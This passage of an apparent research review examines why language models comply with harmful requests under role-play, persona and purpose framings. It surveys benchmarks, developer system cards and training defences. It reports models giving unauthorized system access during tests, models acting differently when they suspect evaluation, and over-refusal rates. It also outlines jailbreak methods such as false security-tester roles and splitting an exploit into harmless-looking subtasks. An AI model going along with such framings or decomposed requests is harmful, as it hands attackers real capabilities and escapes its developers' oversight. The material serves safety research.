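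In at least one recent model, refusal of extremely harmful requests extends well beyond what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes, or that the model itself has acquired preferences. On either account, switching to another character need not remove the refusal. How far refusal carries over would depend on the training and probably on the severity of the request.

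They also discuss behaviour that no plausible character would show, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or complying with a request because it includes a meaningless string of text. They suggest that the model is still trying to write as the Assistant but doing it badly. A commenter on the post asked why they see the string as corrupting the simulation rather than changing the character's mind. The same question applies to role-play. If any harmful reply can come from a different character, a persuaded character or a badly written one, the theory needs an independent way to tell which it was.

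Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the model has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. An intermediate possibility is that training adds a router, a fairly simple mechanism that chooses which character answers. A router that sent blunt requests to a cautious character and stories to a novelist would reproduce much of the role-play problem without the user persuading the cautious character to comply.

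*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) objects to treating the characters as equals. Some chat models, unlike base models, can recognize their own writing, and the paper argues that they are recognizing the Assistant. If so, the Assistant may be harder to displace than the theory implies.

The sharpest criticism in the public discussion of the post was that the theory explains results too easily after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so one critic argued that supporters could also have claimed success if training on such code had left models well behaved. Marks replied that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that the theory predicts only that the model becomes more malicious, not that it becomes mostly malicious. The critic conceded that it was harder to explain away another result, in which models trained to use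 outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were living in the 19th century. But the critic still wanted surprising predictions made in advance, and that seems right.

Another commenter expected the distinction between the model and its Assistant to break down as reinforcement learning grows. Anthropic's researchers thought the theory could become less useful with more of this training, though they had not noticed that happening during 2025, when it expanded a great deal. Lu and colleagues' three models had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off, and none was a frontier model, so their axis can't establish whether the distinction holds in current systems.

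The design of *Story Imprinting* could yield the kind of prediction the critic asked for. Researchers could teach a model to refuse a new type of request only through stories about one sort of character, say a gruff ship's captain. If the model learns refusal as a trait of characters, it should refuse these requests more readily when it plays a sailor than when it plays a librarian, and the default Assistant should start refusing them mainly if it resembles the captain.

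## Evidence from frontier and deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far used open models much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Framing still changes what some leading models refuse. It is harder to say how often a framed request gets seriously harmful help from them, partly because the clearest public test used mild requests, and partly because companies add instructions and filters that make the effect of training hard to see.

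### The debate coach and the campaign manager

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to dodge a claim with a rhetorical trick: pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the speaker, or changing the subject. The 80 claims ranged from the result of a World Cup final to the idea that the Earth is flat. The study used seven framings and no system prompt, and collected almost 24,000 replies, five for each prompt.

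DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 hardly refused anything, at most 1.1% in any framing. The other two models refused at these rates:

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a named trick | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Debate coach writing examples for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Model chooses one of the three tricks | 0.8% | 1.3% |
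| No trick named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| No trick named, political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

The coach framing removed nearly every refusal, much as role-play did in the small open models. But both models refused far more often when the prompt mentioned a political campaign or an intent to manipulate. A framing can therefore make these two models refuse more or less often, depending on the purpose it states.

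Most refusals of direct requests involved one trick, attacking the speaker. Those prompts name a fictional opponent, which may have made them look worse. The name alone can't explain the refusals, though, because the models complied with the coach version, which names the same opponent.

Under the coach framing, 89.2% to 99.1% of replies, depending on the model, named the trick they used, which makes the output look more like a worked example for a class than propaganda. For DeepSeek, the framing seems to have caused the labelling, since coach prompts were a fifth of the total but must account for over 90% of its labelled replies. Claude labelled almost every trick it produced under any framing, so the framing changed how often it helped but not whether it labelled the result.

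A label is easy to delete, and Kanke leaves open whether labelled replies do less damage. GPT-5.5's behaviour was more troubling when the prompt named neither a fallacy nor a campaign. It refused 2.0% of those requests, and the published averages imply that at least 88% of its replies contained neither a label nor a serious disclaimer. These prompts claimed no educational purpose. They just didn't name a fallacy, so GPT-5.5 appears to follow the surface rule that Xue and colleagues found in smaller models.

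Kanke also concludes that the content of a claim hardly affects refusal, because average refusal differed by only 11 points between the most and least refused of the 80 claims. But two of the four models averaged never refuse, so the average reflects only about half of any difference in the other two. Claude refused 54.3% of requests to dodge a factually true claim and 38.7% when the claim was contested, so content had some effect on Claude's refusals. Two language models did all the judging and agreed closely on refusals and labels, but no human checked a sample of their judgments.

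### When a framing should change the answer

The debate coach results illustrate the main objection to counting every lost refusal as a failure. Some of what researchers measure as jailbreaks could be a model sensibly taking account of why someone is asking. Teachers need examples of bad arguments, novelists write about burglars, and historians explain how past atrocities happened. A model that gave the same answer regardless of context would be less useful for all of this work.

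How much a stated purpose should count depends on who states it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user means harm, given a framing, are

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid \text{framing})}{P(\text{good}\mid \text{framing})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{framing}\mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{framing}\mid \text{good})}.$$

Suppose one in ten people who ask for manipulative arguments wants to deceive somebody. If half of the honest users mention teaching and only one in twenty of the dishonest ones does, about 1% of the people who mention teaching are dishonest. Once dishonest users learn that the excuse works and use it just as often, the figure returns to 10% and the model can no longer use the excuse to distinguish the two groups. A 10% share may be acceptable when the request is for a debating trick, but even 1% is far too high when it is for help with a biological weapon.

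A framing can also change what the user gets. A burglary scene needs tension and a plausible character, but it rarely needs working instructions. The test is therefore whether the reply would still give harmful help without the story, and only a rise in such replies is a real failure. The eight-way experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues measured harmful compliance, so this objection doesn't refute its result, although their trouble scoring replies to harmless twins shows how hard it is to separate harmful help from harmless. The objection is much stronger against DeflectBench, where the "harm" is a paragraph of bad argument labelled with its name.

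### A crime in a simulation

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It gave eight models from 2025 the role of an attacker in a text simulation of 40 crimes, including theft, kidnapping and arson, set in 11 fictional places such as a hospital and a prison. On each turn, the model chose an action, a second model estimated how likely it was to work, and a third updated the world, including guards who could catch the attacker.

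All eight models planned and carried out crimes in role-play. Under the main judge, success rates ranged from 14.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 70.8% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.6. Because the researchers designed the role to get past refusals, they measured what the models did afterwards rather than how often they declined to take part.

The prompt also told the models, truthfully, that they were in a simulation meant to find weaknesses in security. A thriller writer makes the same sort of plan, so the models' willingness to play is weak evidence of bad training unless their plans would also help a real criminal. Some might, because the most sophisticated behaviour involved deceiving people and coordinating a team, which depends less on the invented building than picking a particular lock does. But the study didn't test whether the plans would be useful outside the game.

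In 133 of 960 runs, the models used more force or destruction than the crime required, which is harder to explain as good acting. The rate was 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.3% for DeepSeek-R1. For example, a model told to play a thief might play a violent one. A change of character would explain this, but so would the amount of violence in crime fiction.

After the crimes, the researchers showed each model the log of its own run and asked multiple-choice questions about it, including whether the model had produced three of the listed actions. In one condition they added nothing about the log. In another they claimed that a user had carried out the plans in real life, that they had evidence, and that responsibility depended on who had formed the plan. Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 4.5% of the time without these claims and 73.2% of the time with them. Haiku 4.5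 refused 91.8% of the time even without them. The six models from other companies refused 0% of the time in every condition.

The refusals came after the simulated crime was over, when models declined to discuss it, so they don't show that Claude refused to commit a crime once it was real while the other six models carried on. An honest answer to a question about what happened seems at least as good as a refusal, and the other six correctly acknowledged the actions 88% to 100% of the time. The "refusals" also include replies that didn't follow the required format.

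Sonnet's acknowledgements also fell when Tang and colleagues mentioned only responsibility. The drop was 52.7 points, almost the same as the 54.5 points for the simpler claim that the events were real, so Sonnet may have been reacting to an accusation. To test whether the simulation framing makes models more willing to commit crimes, researchers would have to run the same tasks while varying whether the model believes they are real, and count refusals during the run.

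### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Developers also test framed requests, on newer models and with more serious content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model sold with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests with its production filters switched off, which makes the results unusually useful for judging the model's training.

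On single harmful requests in seven languages, the model gave harmful help 5.33% of the time through the API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat site reduced this to 0.47% without any change to the model's parameters, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%. Even in a frontier model, then, how well safety training works depends heavily on the surrounding text. Anthropic's prompt made the model safer, but a jailbreak exploits the same sensitivity to make the model less safe.

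The new model was not safer than its predecessors on this test. Without a system prompt, the previous models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, scored 96.34% and 96.94%. Most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the new model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Whether or not that reply deserved to fail, a frontier model can open with a refusal and still give what its developer counts as harmful help, so the opening determines a reply's safety less reliably than Young's theory implies.

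Anthropic describes a weakness to framed requests but gives no separate rate for them. Its experts read conversations in which another Claude model played a user and gradually steered towards harm. They thought Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests about violent extremism, for example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic's testers noticed a similar susceptibility to fiction and role-play in Opus 5, although the company had reported high harmless response rates for that model on single requests.

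Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive. But without results for the same requests made both directly and with the framing, we can't tell whether the framing eliminated 1% or 20% of the model's refusals. The baseline is also the previous model, which was not immune either.

Some of the descriptions closely resemble what researchers found in the small models. In child-safety conversations, Mythos 5.1 still recognized risk when requests had an academic or protective framing, but it sometimes accepted the framing anyway and gave operational detail. Anthropic judged that the detail was already available in protective literature and would not meaningfully help an offender. Across these conversations, the model behaved appropriately 84% of the time without a system prompt and 100% with the chat site's prompt. Evidently, a leading model can still recognize a danger without acting on it,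 although Anthropic inferred this from the model's writing, not its activations.

The model also had trouble holding a position, sometimes helping before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxing a limit it had already set. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the opposite trend in long, harmless conversations, where refusals came back.

In one set of tests, however, Mythos 5.1 complied only in part. It helped with the legitimate messages for a social-media campaign, then declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent people. A refusal rate would not describe that conversation well, since the model both helped and refused, and was probably right to do each.

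### What the filters hide

In those conversations, Anthropic tested the model without the filters that products add for ordinary users. These filters are usually smaller models. Anthropic describes one such system in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request or a harmful output, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model. The resulting refusal or weaker answer doesn't come from Fable's own training.

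Safety filters have already confused outside measurements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, reports that one evaluator found nearly 100% refusal on biology and cybersecurity questions. In another benchmark, the system refused about 35% of tasks, flagging science questions and switching to another model partway through. Some published scores mixed Fable's answers with those of its replacement. These refusals came from the filter, so they are not evidence of deep safety training.

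In a made-up example, one model gives harmful help on 5% of framed requests, and its filter stops 95% of those replies. Another gives harmful help on 50%, and its filter stops 99.5%. Both products give users harmful help on 0.25% of framed requests, even though the second model itself does so ten times as often as the first. A filter that reads only the finished reply may also be harder to fool with role-play, because it isn't asked to play a character. That would make the product's behavior a particularly poor guide to how the model itself handles framed requests.

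External tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced impressive results for the product, but they also can't show how many of the attempts the model would have refused without its filters. Contractors from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. An automated attacker from Gray Swan tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

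Anthropic's models allow a fairly clean comparison. According to the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the latest Fable and Mythos are also the same model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers with approved access to Mythos could send both versions the same direct and framed requests in those subjects, and the difference would show the effect of Fable's extra safeguards. Isolating the effect of training would still require switching off the safeguards that remain on Mythos.

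### Tests that the model recognizes

Even with every filter off, a test may not show how a model treats real users, because the model may notice that it is being tested. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state suggested that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

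In role-play, a model that suspects a safety test might refuse a story it would otherwise have continued, or it might decide that nothing is real and help plan a heist it would otherwise have refused. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in a passage that cheema quotes, asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and calls it prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. Applied strictly, this guidance would give a model reason to hesitate in VirtualCrime, but it can hardly apply in full to ordinary fiction, where the model and the user both know the events are invented.

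Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, compared how often Qwen3-32B, an open model well short of the frontier, refused when its reasoning mentioned a test and when it didn't. They sampled 500 replies to each of 55 adversarial prompts that often made the model mention a test. The model refused 79.8% of the time when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 34.7% when it mentioned no test.

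If suspicion causes the extra refusals, tests that use well-known jailbreak prompts could make models look safer than they are with an original story. But the more obviously harmful prompts may also be the ones that look like tests. Giving every prompt equal weight narrows the gap between the highest and lowest of those rates from 45 points to 35, but doesn't remove this problem. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted thoughts about testing into the model's reasoning to test their effect. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of which kind of thought raised compliance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether suspicion causes the extra refusals.

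### False roles outside the laboratory

Real attackers use false roles. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude for much of the work. They told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing. They also divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

This is closer to persuading the Assistant than to replacing it with a villainous persona. A real security tester may need much of the same help, and a model usually cannot check who employs the user. Better recognition of harmful requests would help only if something in the conversation revealed the user's purpose. In Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so the weakness remained ten months later.

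Dividing the work into small tasks is a different problem. Trajectory Labs' testers did something similar with Fable 5.1, asking for fixes, explanations and small utilities that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing the target or the goal. In four sessions they eventually obtained an exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. When the testers stated the objective, the safeguards blocked the request. Deeper refusal training would help little here, because each request was acceptable on its own. Defenders have to connect requests across conversations or monitor what the user does with the answers.

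A false framing can do damage even when nobody intends to deceive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models were also running without the usual cybersecurity filters, as is normal in such tests. These were testing accidents, not misuse, but they show why being told that it is in a simulation doesn't always excuse what a model does.

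Cases like these are poor evidence of how often framing works. A company can disclose only the misuse it detects, and a false role that gets past the model may also get past the monitoring. Refused attempts produce no misuse to report, and users are more likely to post jailbreaks that succeed than ones that fail. Some of these biases exaggerate the problem and others understate it, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

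Broader searches help somewhat in finding incidents. Anthropic found three of its four incidents in a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, which missed other transcripts that also involved internet access. It identified the fourth after assembling more records, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Those transcripts were mostly from internal tests, where the company could look for a clear sign such as a real web address, but a user's lie about their job leaves no such sign. For framed requests, developers could publish how often a model gives harmful help on the same requests with and without the framing, and with the system prompt and filters switched on and off separately. This would be more useful than a list of incidents.

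## Changes to training that test the explanations

Each explanation of why models comply in role-play suggests a change to training. If a model recognizes harm but no longer refuses in response, training could restore that link. If refusal is a trait of one character, developers could train the model to have a more protective character. If the start of a reply determines whether the model complies, developers could train it to decide explicitly at that point. Researchers have tried all three changes, and the results also help test the explanations.

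The most informative tests use framings that were absent from training. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their past-tense training only on more past-tense requests, so they couldn't tell whether it generalized to other framings. A good test also measures over-refusal and compares the model with one given ordinary refusal training on the same requests, because almost any extra safety training helps somewhat.

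### Reconnecting refusal to the recognition of harm

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first examined how three kinds of successful jailbreak affect the separate signals for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal before the reply began. Requests reworded by another model registered as harmless but still partly activated the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code activated neither signal. Once the model was writing its harmful reply, the harm signal was strong for the first two kinds and weak for the code.

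HARC trains a model to activate both signals on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the model's state at the end of the request and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between its state just before the reply and the refusal direction. On a harmful prompt, the method minimizes

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

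where $m$ is a target level. In an invented example with $m = 0.5$, a model that sees the harm but barely moves towards refusal might have cosines of 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is then 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal. The researchers apply the same loss to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. They add some ordinary training on refusals, plus a KL penalty that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

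Either term in this formula can fall without the other, so the formula doesn't tie the two signals together. But after training, the two directions were much more closely aligned in the layers that the loss targeted.

The table shows harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B under four attacks, with over-refusal on XSTest in the last row. The ordinary version was trained with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts.

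| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Rewording by another model | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Disguise as code | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC nearly eliminated harmful replies to the fiction and persuasion attacks but did little to stop the code attack. This fits the explanation, because HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that the model already has. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B, where the rate of harmful replies fell below 1% for the three plain-language attacks but only from 68.8% to 24.2% for the code attack.

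However, ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the effect of the fiction attack, so the new loss can account for only the last eight points. HARC has a clearer advantage in over-refusal and ability. Its average score on five ability tests stayed at about 71%, while the ordinary version's fell to 63%. The KL penalty could explain much of that difference, since the ordinary version had none.

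Training only the states before the reply, or only those during it, reduced harmful compliance about as much on average as training both. Developers can therefore intervene before the reply begins, when the harm contrast fades, or during the reply, by training the model to react to what it is writing.

Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed around their method. Their main tests also left out the persona prompts from their analysis, and the closest attack they included was nested fiction. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the method.

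### Training in a protective character

The theory that refusal is a trait of the Assistant suggests changing the character rather than its reaction to particular requests. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a large model invent a kind, honest and principled person, then answer about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values as that person would. They rewrote many of the questions as everyday situations, such as an invitation to a neighbour's home. They also added refusals of 240 harmful questions, written in the person's voice and giving the person's reasons. The training examples never describe the character, so the model being trained has to infer it from the answers.

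The comparison model learned generic refusals of the same 240 questions. The rest of its training data was ordinary conversations, and the total length was almost exactly the same.

On new plain questions from the same two collections, neither method left any model with a harmful compliance rate above 2.5%. That test was too much like the training to separate them. The researchers also put questions into jailbreak templates, which the training had not used. These are the harmful compliance rates on one set of templates, mostly ones that assign an unrestricted persona:

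| Starting model | Before | Generic refusals | Protective character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| LRC-4B, base | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

Training on generic refusals of plain questions largely carried over to persona prompts, at least in three of the base models. A strict coverage explanation, in which a model refuses only in the kinds of framing it was trained on, doesn't predict this. Training on the protective character worked better than generic refusals in three base models but worse in both chat models. Pang and colleagues suggest that a chat model already has a character, which the new one has to displace. That explanation is consistent with the theory, but it is also convenient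 and was made after the fact.

The character also helped when the researchers supplied the start of a compliant reply. Averaged over three tests, Llama with the character gave harmful replies 16.5% of the time, compared with 42.6% after training on generic refusals. Neither version was trained on replies that start badly, so a model can recover from a bad opening without the kind of examples that Qi and colleagues used.

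Whether the character was responsible is less clear. When Pang and colleagues left out the everyday situations, so that refusals made up more of the data, three of the four base models resisted these openings better. Gemma's harmful replies fell from 23.3% to 4.4%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests it fully answered also fell, from 42.0% to 9.6%. The refusals may therefore provide much of the protection, and the everyday situations may mainly restore some helpfulness.

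Over-refusal was high in every version. Llama fully answered 54.0% of the harmless requests after training on the full data, compared with 30.0% after training on generic refusals. Average scores on nine ability tests changed by little more than a point.

The refusals in the protective character's voice also gave reasons based on empathy or professional ethics, and *Refuse without Refusal* found that training on explanations reduces over-refusal. A useful control would be to train on refusals of the same 240 questions by a character who explains why but has no special concern for others, such as a bored clerk. If this training worked equally well, the reasons would matter more than the role.

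### Personality without harmful examples

A stricter test of the character theory would leave harmful requests out of training. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models to disagree with just 66 statements of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people".

They made this harder with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations while it answers. Let $f(s)$ be the activations for a statement $s$ and $y$ the correct disagreement. The method roughly solves

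$$\min_\theta \sum_s \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid f(s)+\delta)\big].$$

The inner step searches for the disturbance $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes the model most likely to comply. The outer step then trains the model to refuse despite that disturbance.

After 30 rounds, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful help on HarmBench, either in response to direct requests or under five kinds of attack, including two in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Scores for knowledge, arithmetic and factual accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers stopped there because more training reduced ability. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with the same settings. Over-refusal on a difficult set of harmless requests rose from 53% to 66%, compared with 99% after adversarial training on nearly 5,000 harmful prompts.

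This would look like strong support for the character theory if not for the controls, whose results a good character can't explain. Harmful compliance also fell to 5% or less when Merzouk and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree that it insults people. Shuffling the answers or using traits unrelated to safety had the same effect.

The controls damaged general ability much more, and a damaged model is less able to give harmful help. The original version kept its ability, so damage is a poor explanation for its safety. The content of the statements seems to affect how much ability the model loses during safety training, but it isn't needed to make the model refuse.

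Another possible explanation is that "I do not agree" resembles the opening of a refusal. Training only on agreement with good traits lowered harmful compliance by a similar amount, though it reduced the models' abilities more, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. The researchers propose comparing the direction for disagreement with the direction for refusal, which would show whether the training had only strengthened these chat models' existing refusals.

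OpenAI researchers trained traits more directly in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. The character theory predicts this, but the training targeted good behaviour in general, so the results are less direct evidence about refusals in role-play.

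### Deciding before answering

If the first part of a reply determines the rest, developers can make the model safer by training what it writes first. *ShallowDefend* trains the model to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches a known label, which is "refuse" for conversations built from a harmful request and "comply" for ordinary ones, so no judge has to read the reply. A second version uses a judge and adds the option of redirecting the user safely.

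The training conversations used five known ways of spreading a harmful request over several turns. After training with the simple labels, Llama-3.1-8B replied safely to new harmful requests from HarmBench 99.5% of the time. It replied safely only 58.5% of the time to attacks written by human testers, which tested whether the defence carried over to methods that the training had not included.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations did almost as well against the human testers, at 55.1%. The version trained with a judge reached 71.1%. The new method had a much larger advantage in Qwen3-8B. Training with the simple labels produced 75.2% safe replies and training with the judge produced 63.1%, compared with 35.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

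A Llama model did worse against the human testers than the original model when its format kept the assessment of the request but dropped the decision. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision did much less harm to safety. Writing about the user's intentions evidently isn't enough unless the model also states a decision. This supports the idea that an early commitment controls the rest of the reply, and it fits Ri and colleagues' finding that visible deliberation often has little effect on whether a model refuses.

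The method made models more cautious with all users. On XSB, another test of over-refusal, refusals of harmless requests rose from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen with the simple labels. Ability scores barely changed, but the researchers measured them without the chat format, and safety training has little influence outside that format.

These attacks unfold over a conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about a single role-play prompt. A role-play version of the test could have the model decide, as the Assistant, whether to comply before it starts writing as the character. If that restored refusals, it would suggest that the persona mainly affects what the model writes after it takes on the role.

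### Reasoning, rules and preferences

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. The method teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. This could cover more cases, since a written rule can apply to a framing that no training example contains. But the model still has to recognize that the rule applies, and a persuasive story might prevent it from doing so.

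Nguyen and colleagues later tested something similar, using reasoning about whether requests are harmful instead of a set of written rules. They trained three separate versions of each of three base models: one on ordinary supervised examples, one on examples in which reasoning written by GPT-4o comes before the answer, and one with ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO learns from preferred and rejected replies, but it doesn't use a reference model.

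StrongREJECT here includes direct requests and six well-known jailbreak styles, one of them role-play. The requests in WildJailbreak are disguised in more varied ways. The first two columns of figures show harmful compliance rates, and the last shows over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
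| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preferences | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preferences | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, preferences | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning made Llama and Gemma much safer on the well-known styles and reduced over-refusal in all three models. Ordinary training had left Llama and Gemma especially open to the role-play and persona prompts. But on WildJailbreak, reasoning barely helped Llama and didn't help Qwen. In one example, Llama classed a disguised request for misinformation as safe in its reasoning, then complied. Reasoning can help a model apply a lesson more consistently, but it doesn't help much when the model misjudges the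 request.

Preference training gave the lowest harmful compliance throughout, and its advantage on WildJailbreak is too large to be chance. This counts against the view that a deeper defence has to involve explicit reasoning, though differences in the training data may explain part of the advantage. The other two methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety collection, while preference training needed paired replies and used a separate set of 11,179 prompts.

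The three methods also left different structures inside the models. In Llama, the strongest influence on refusal after ordinary training was a single attention head, which suppressed it. After reasoning training, it was a feed-forward block that promoted refusal, and after preference training the influence was more spread out. In Gemma, ordinary and preference training both spread refusal fairly evenly across the parts the researchers tested.

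None of the three training methods met all the requirements that Nguyen and colleagues set: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, steering towards safety that doesn't damage ability, and mistakes that small edits can correct. When the researchers steered Llama towards refusal, accuracy on a set of knowledge questions fell to zero in the versions given ordinary or preference training, and to 4.0% in the version given reasoning training. Gemma kept its accuracy under steering. Its reasoning version was the easiest to correct, and edits reduced its harmful compliance on a WildJailbreak sample by up to 18.8 points, but it started out less accurate than the other two versions. Gemma's preference version refused too many harmless requests, and editing one attention head did not fix this.

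Part of this conflict seems unavoidable. If refusal depends on many components, removing one won't disable it, but adjusting one won't correct it either. It is less clear that the conflict with ability is unavoidable. Nguyen and colleagues object to reasoning mainly because it requires extra computation, but limiting computation isn't one of their three requirements. They also write in their summary that reasoning improved safety the most, although preference training did better in every comparison in the main results. Their "trilemma" is based on nine fairly small models and may not hold for other methods.

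### What a model reads before safety training

Developers can also change what a model learns about AI systems before they train it to behave like one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which a model is trained on synthetic documents about its specification, a written account of how it should behave. Two models given identical alignment training then developed different values, depending on which specification their documents described. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

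This result suggests a different view of the coverage gap, in which the documents a model was trained on earlier may influence whether it learns a narrow or a broad rule from the same refusal examples. To test this on role-play, researchers could train one model on documents explaining that its limits still apply when it plays a character, omit those documents for a second model, and then train both on refusals of direct requests only. If the first model refused more often in role-play, it would have learned a broader rule from the same examples.

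In 2026, Tice and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining, using data about well-behaved AI. On the character theory, such data should matter because a base model learns what an AI assistant is like from its pretraining text. If the assistant character it is most likely to produce is already careful, safety training has less to change.

Some recent base models already tend to refuse harmful requests. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) trained open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other topics, but some often refused harmful requests. Their pretraining data probably contained many examples of chatbots refusing. In these models, unlike in the base version of Llama-2, safety fine-tuning may strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

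### Training a model not to refuse

Shallowness may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from safety training in particular. Researchers can test this with helpful-only models, which developers train to comply with every request, mainly to measure dangerous abilities without refusals getting in the way. If fine-tuning tends to be shallow, this training should be shallow too.

Khursheed and colleagues tested three helpful-only Claude models, two based on Qwen, and several they trained themselves. Some of the old behaviour remained. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. It and Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given. The researchers reproduced the regret by training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on simple examples of compliance.

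Most of the existing models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model trained to do whatever it is told should have obeyed this instruction. The training therefore seems to have disabled refusal without making the models more obedient in general, much as removing an activation direction does.

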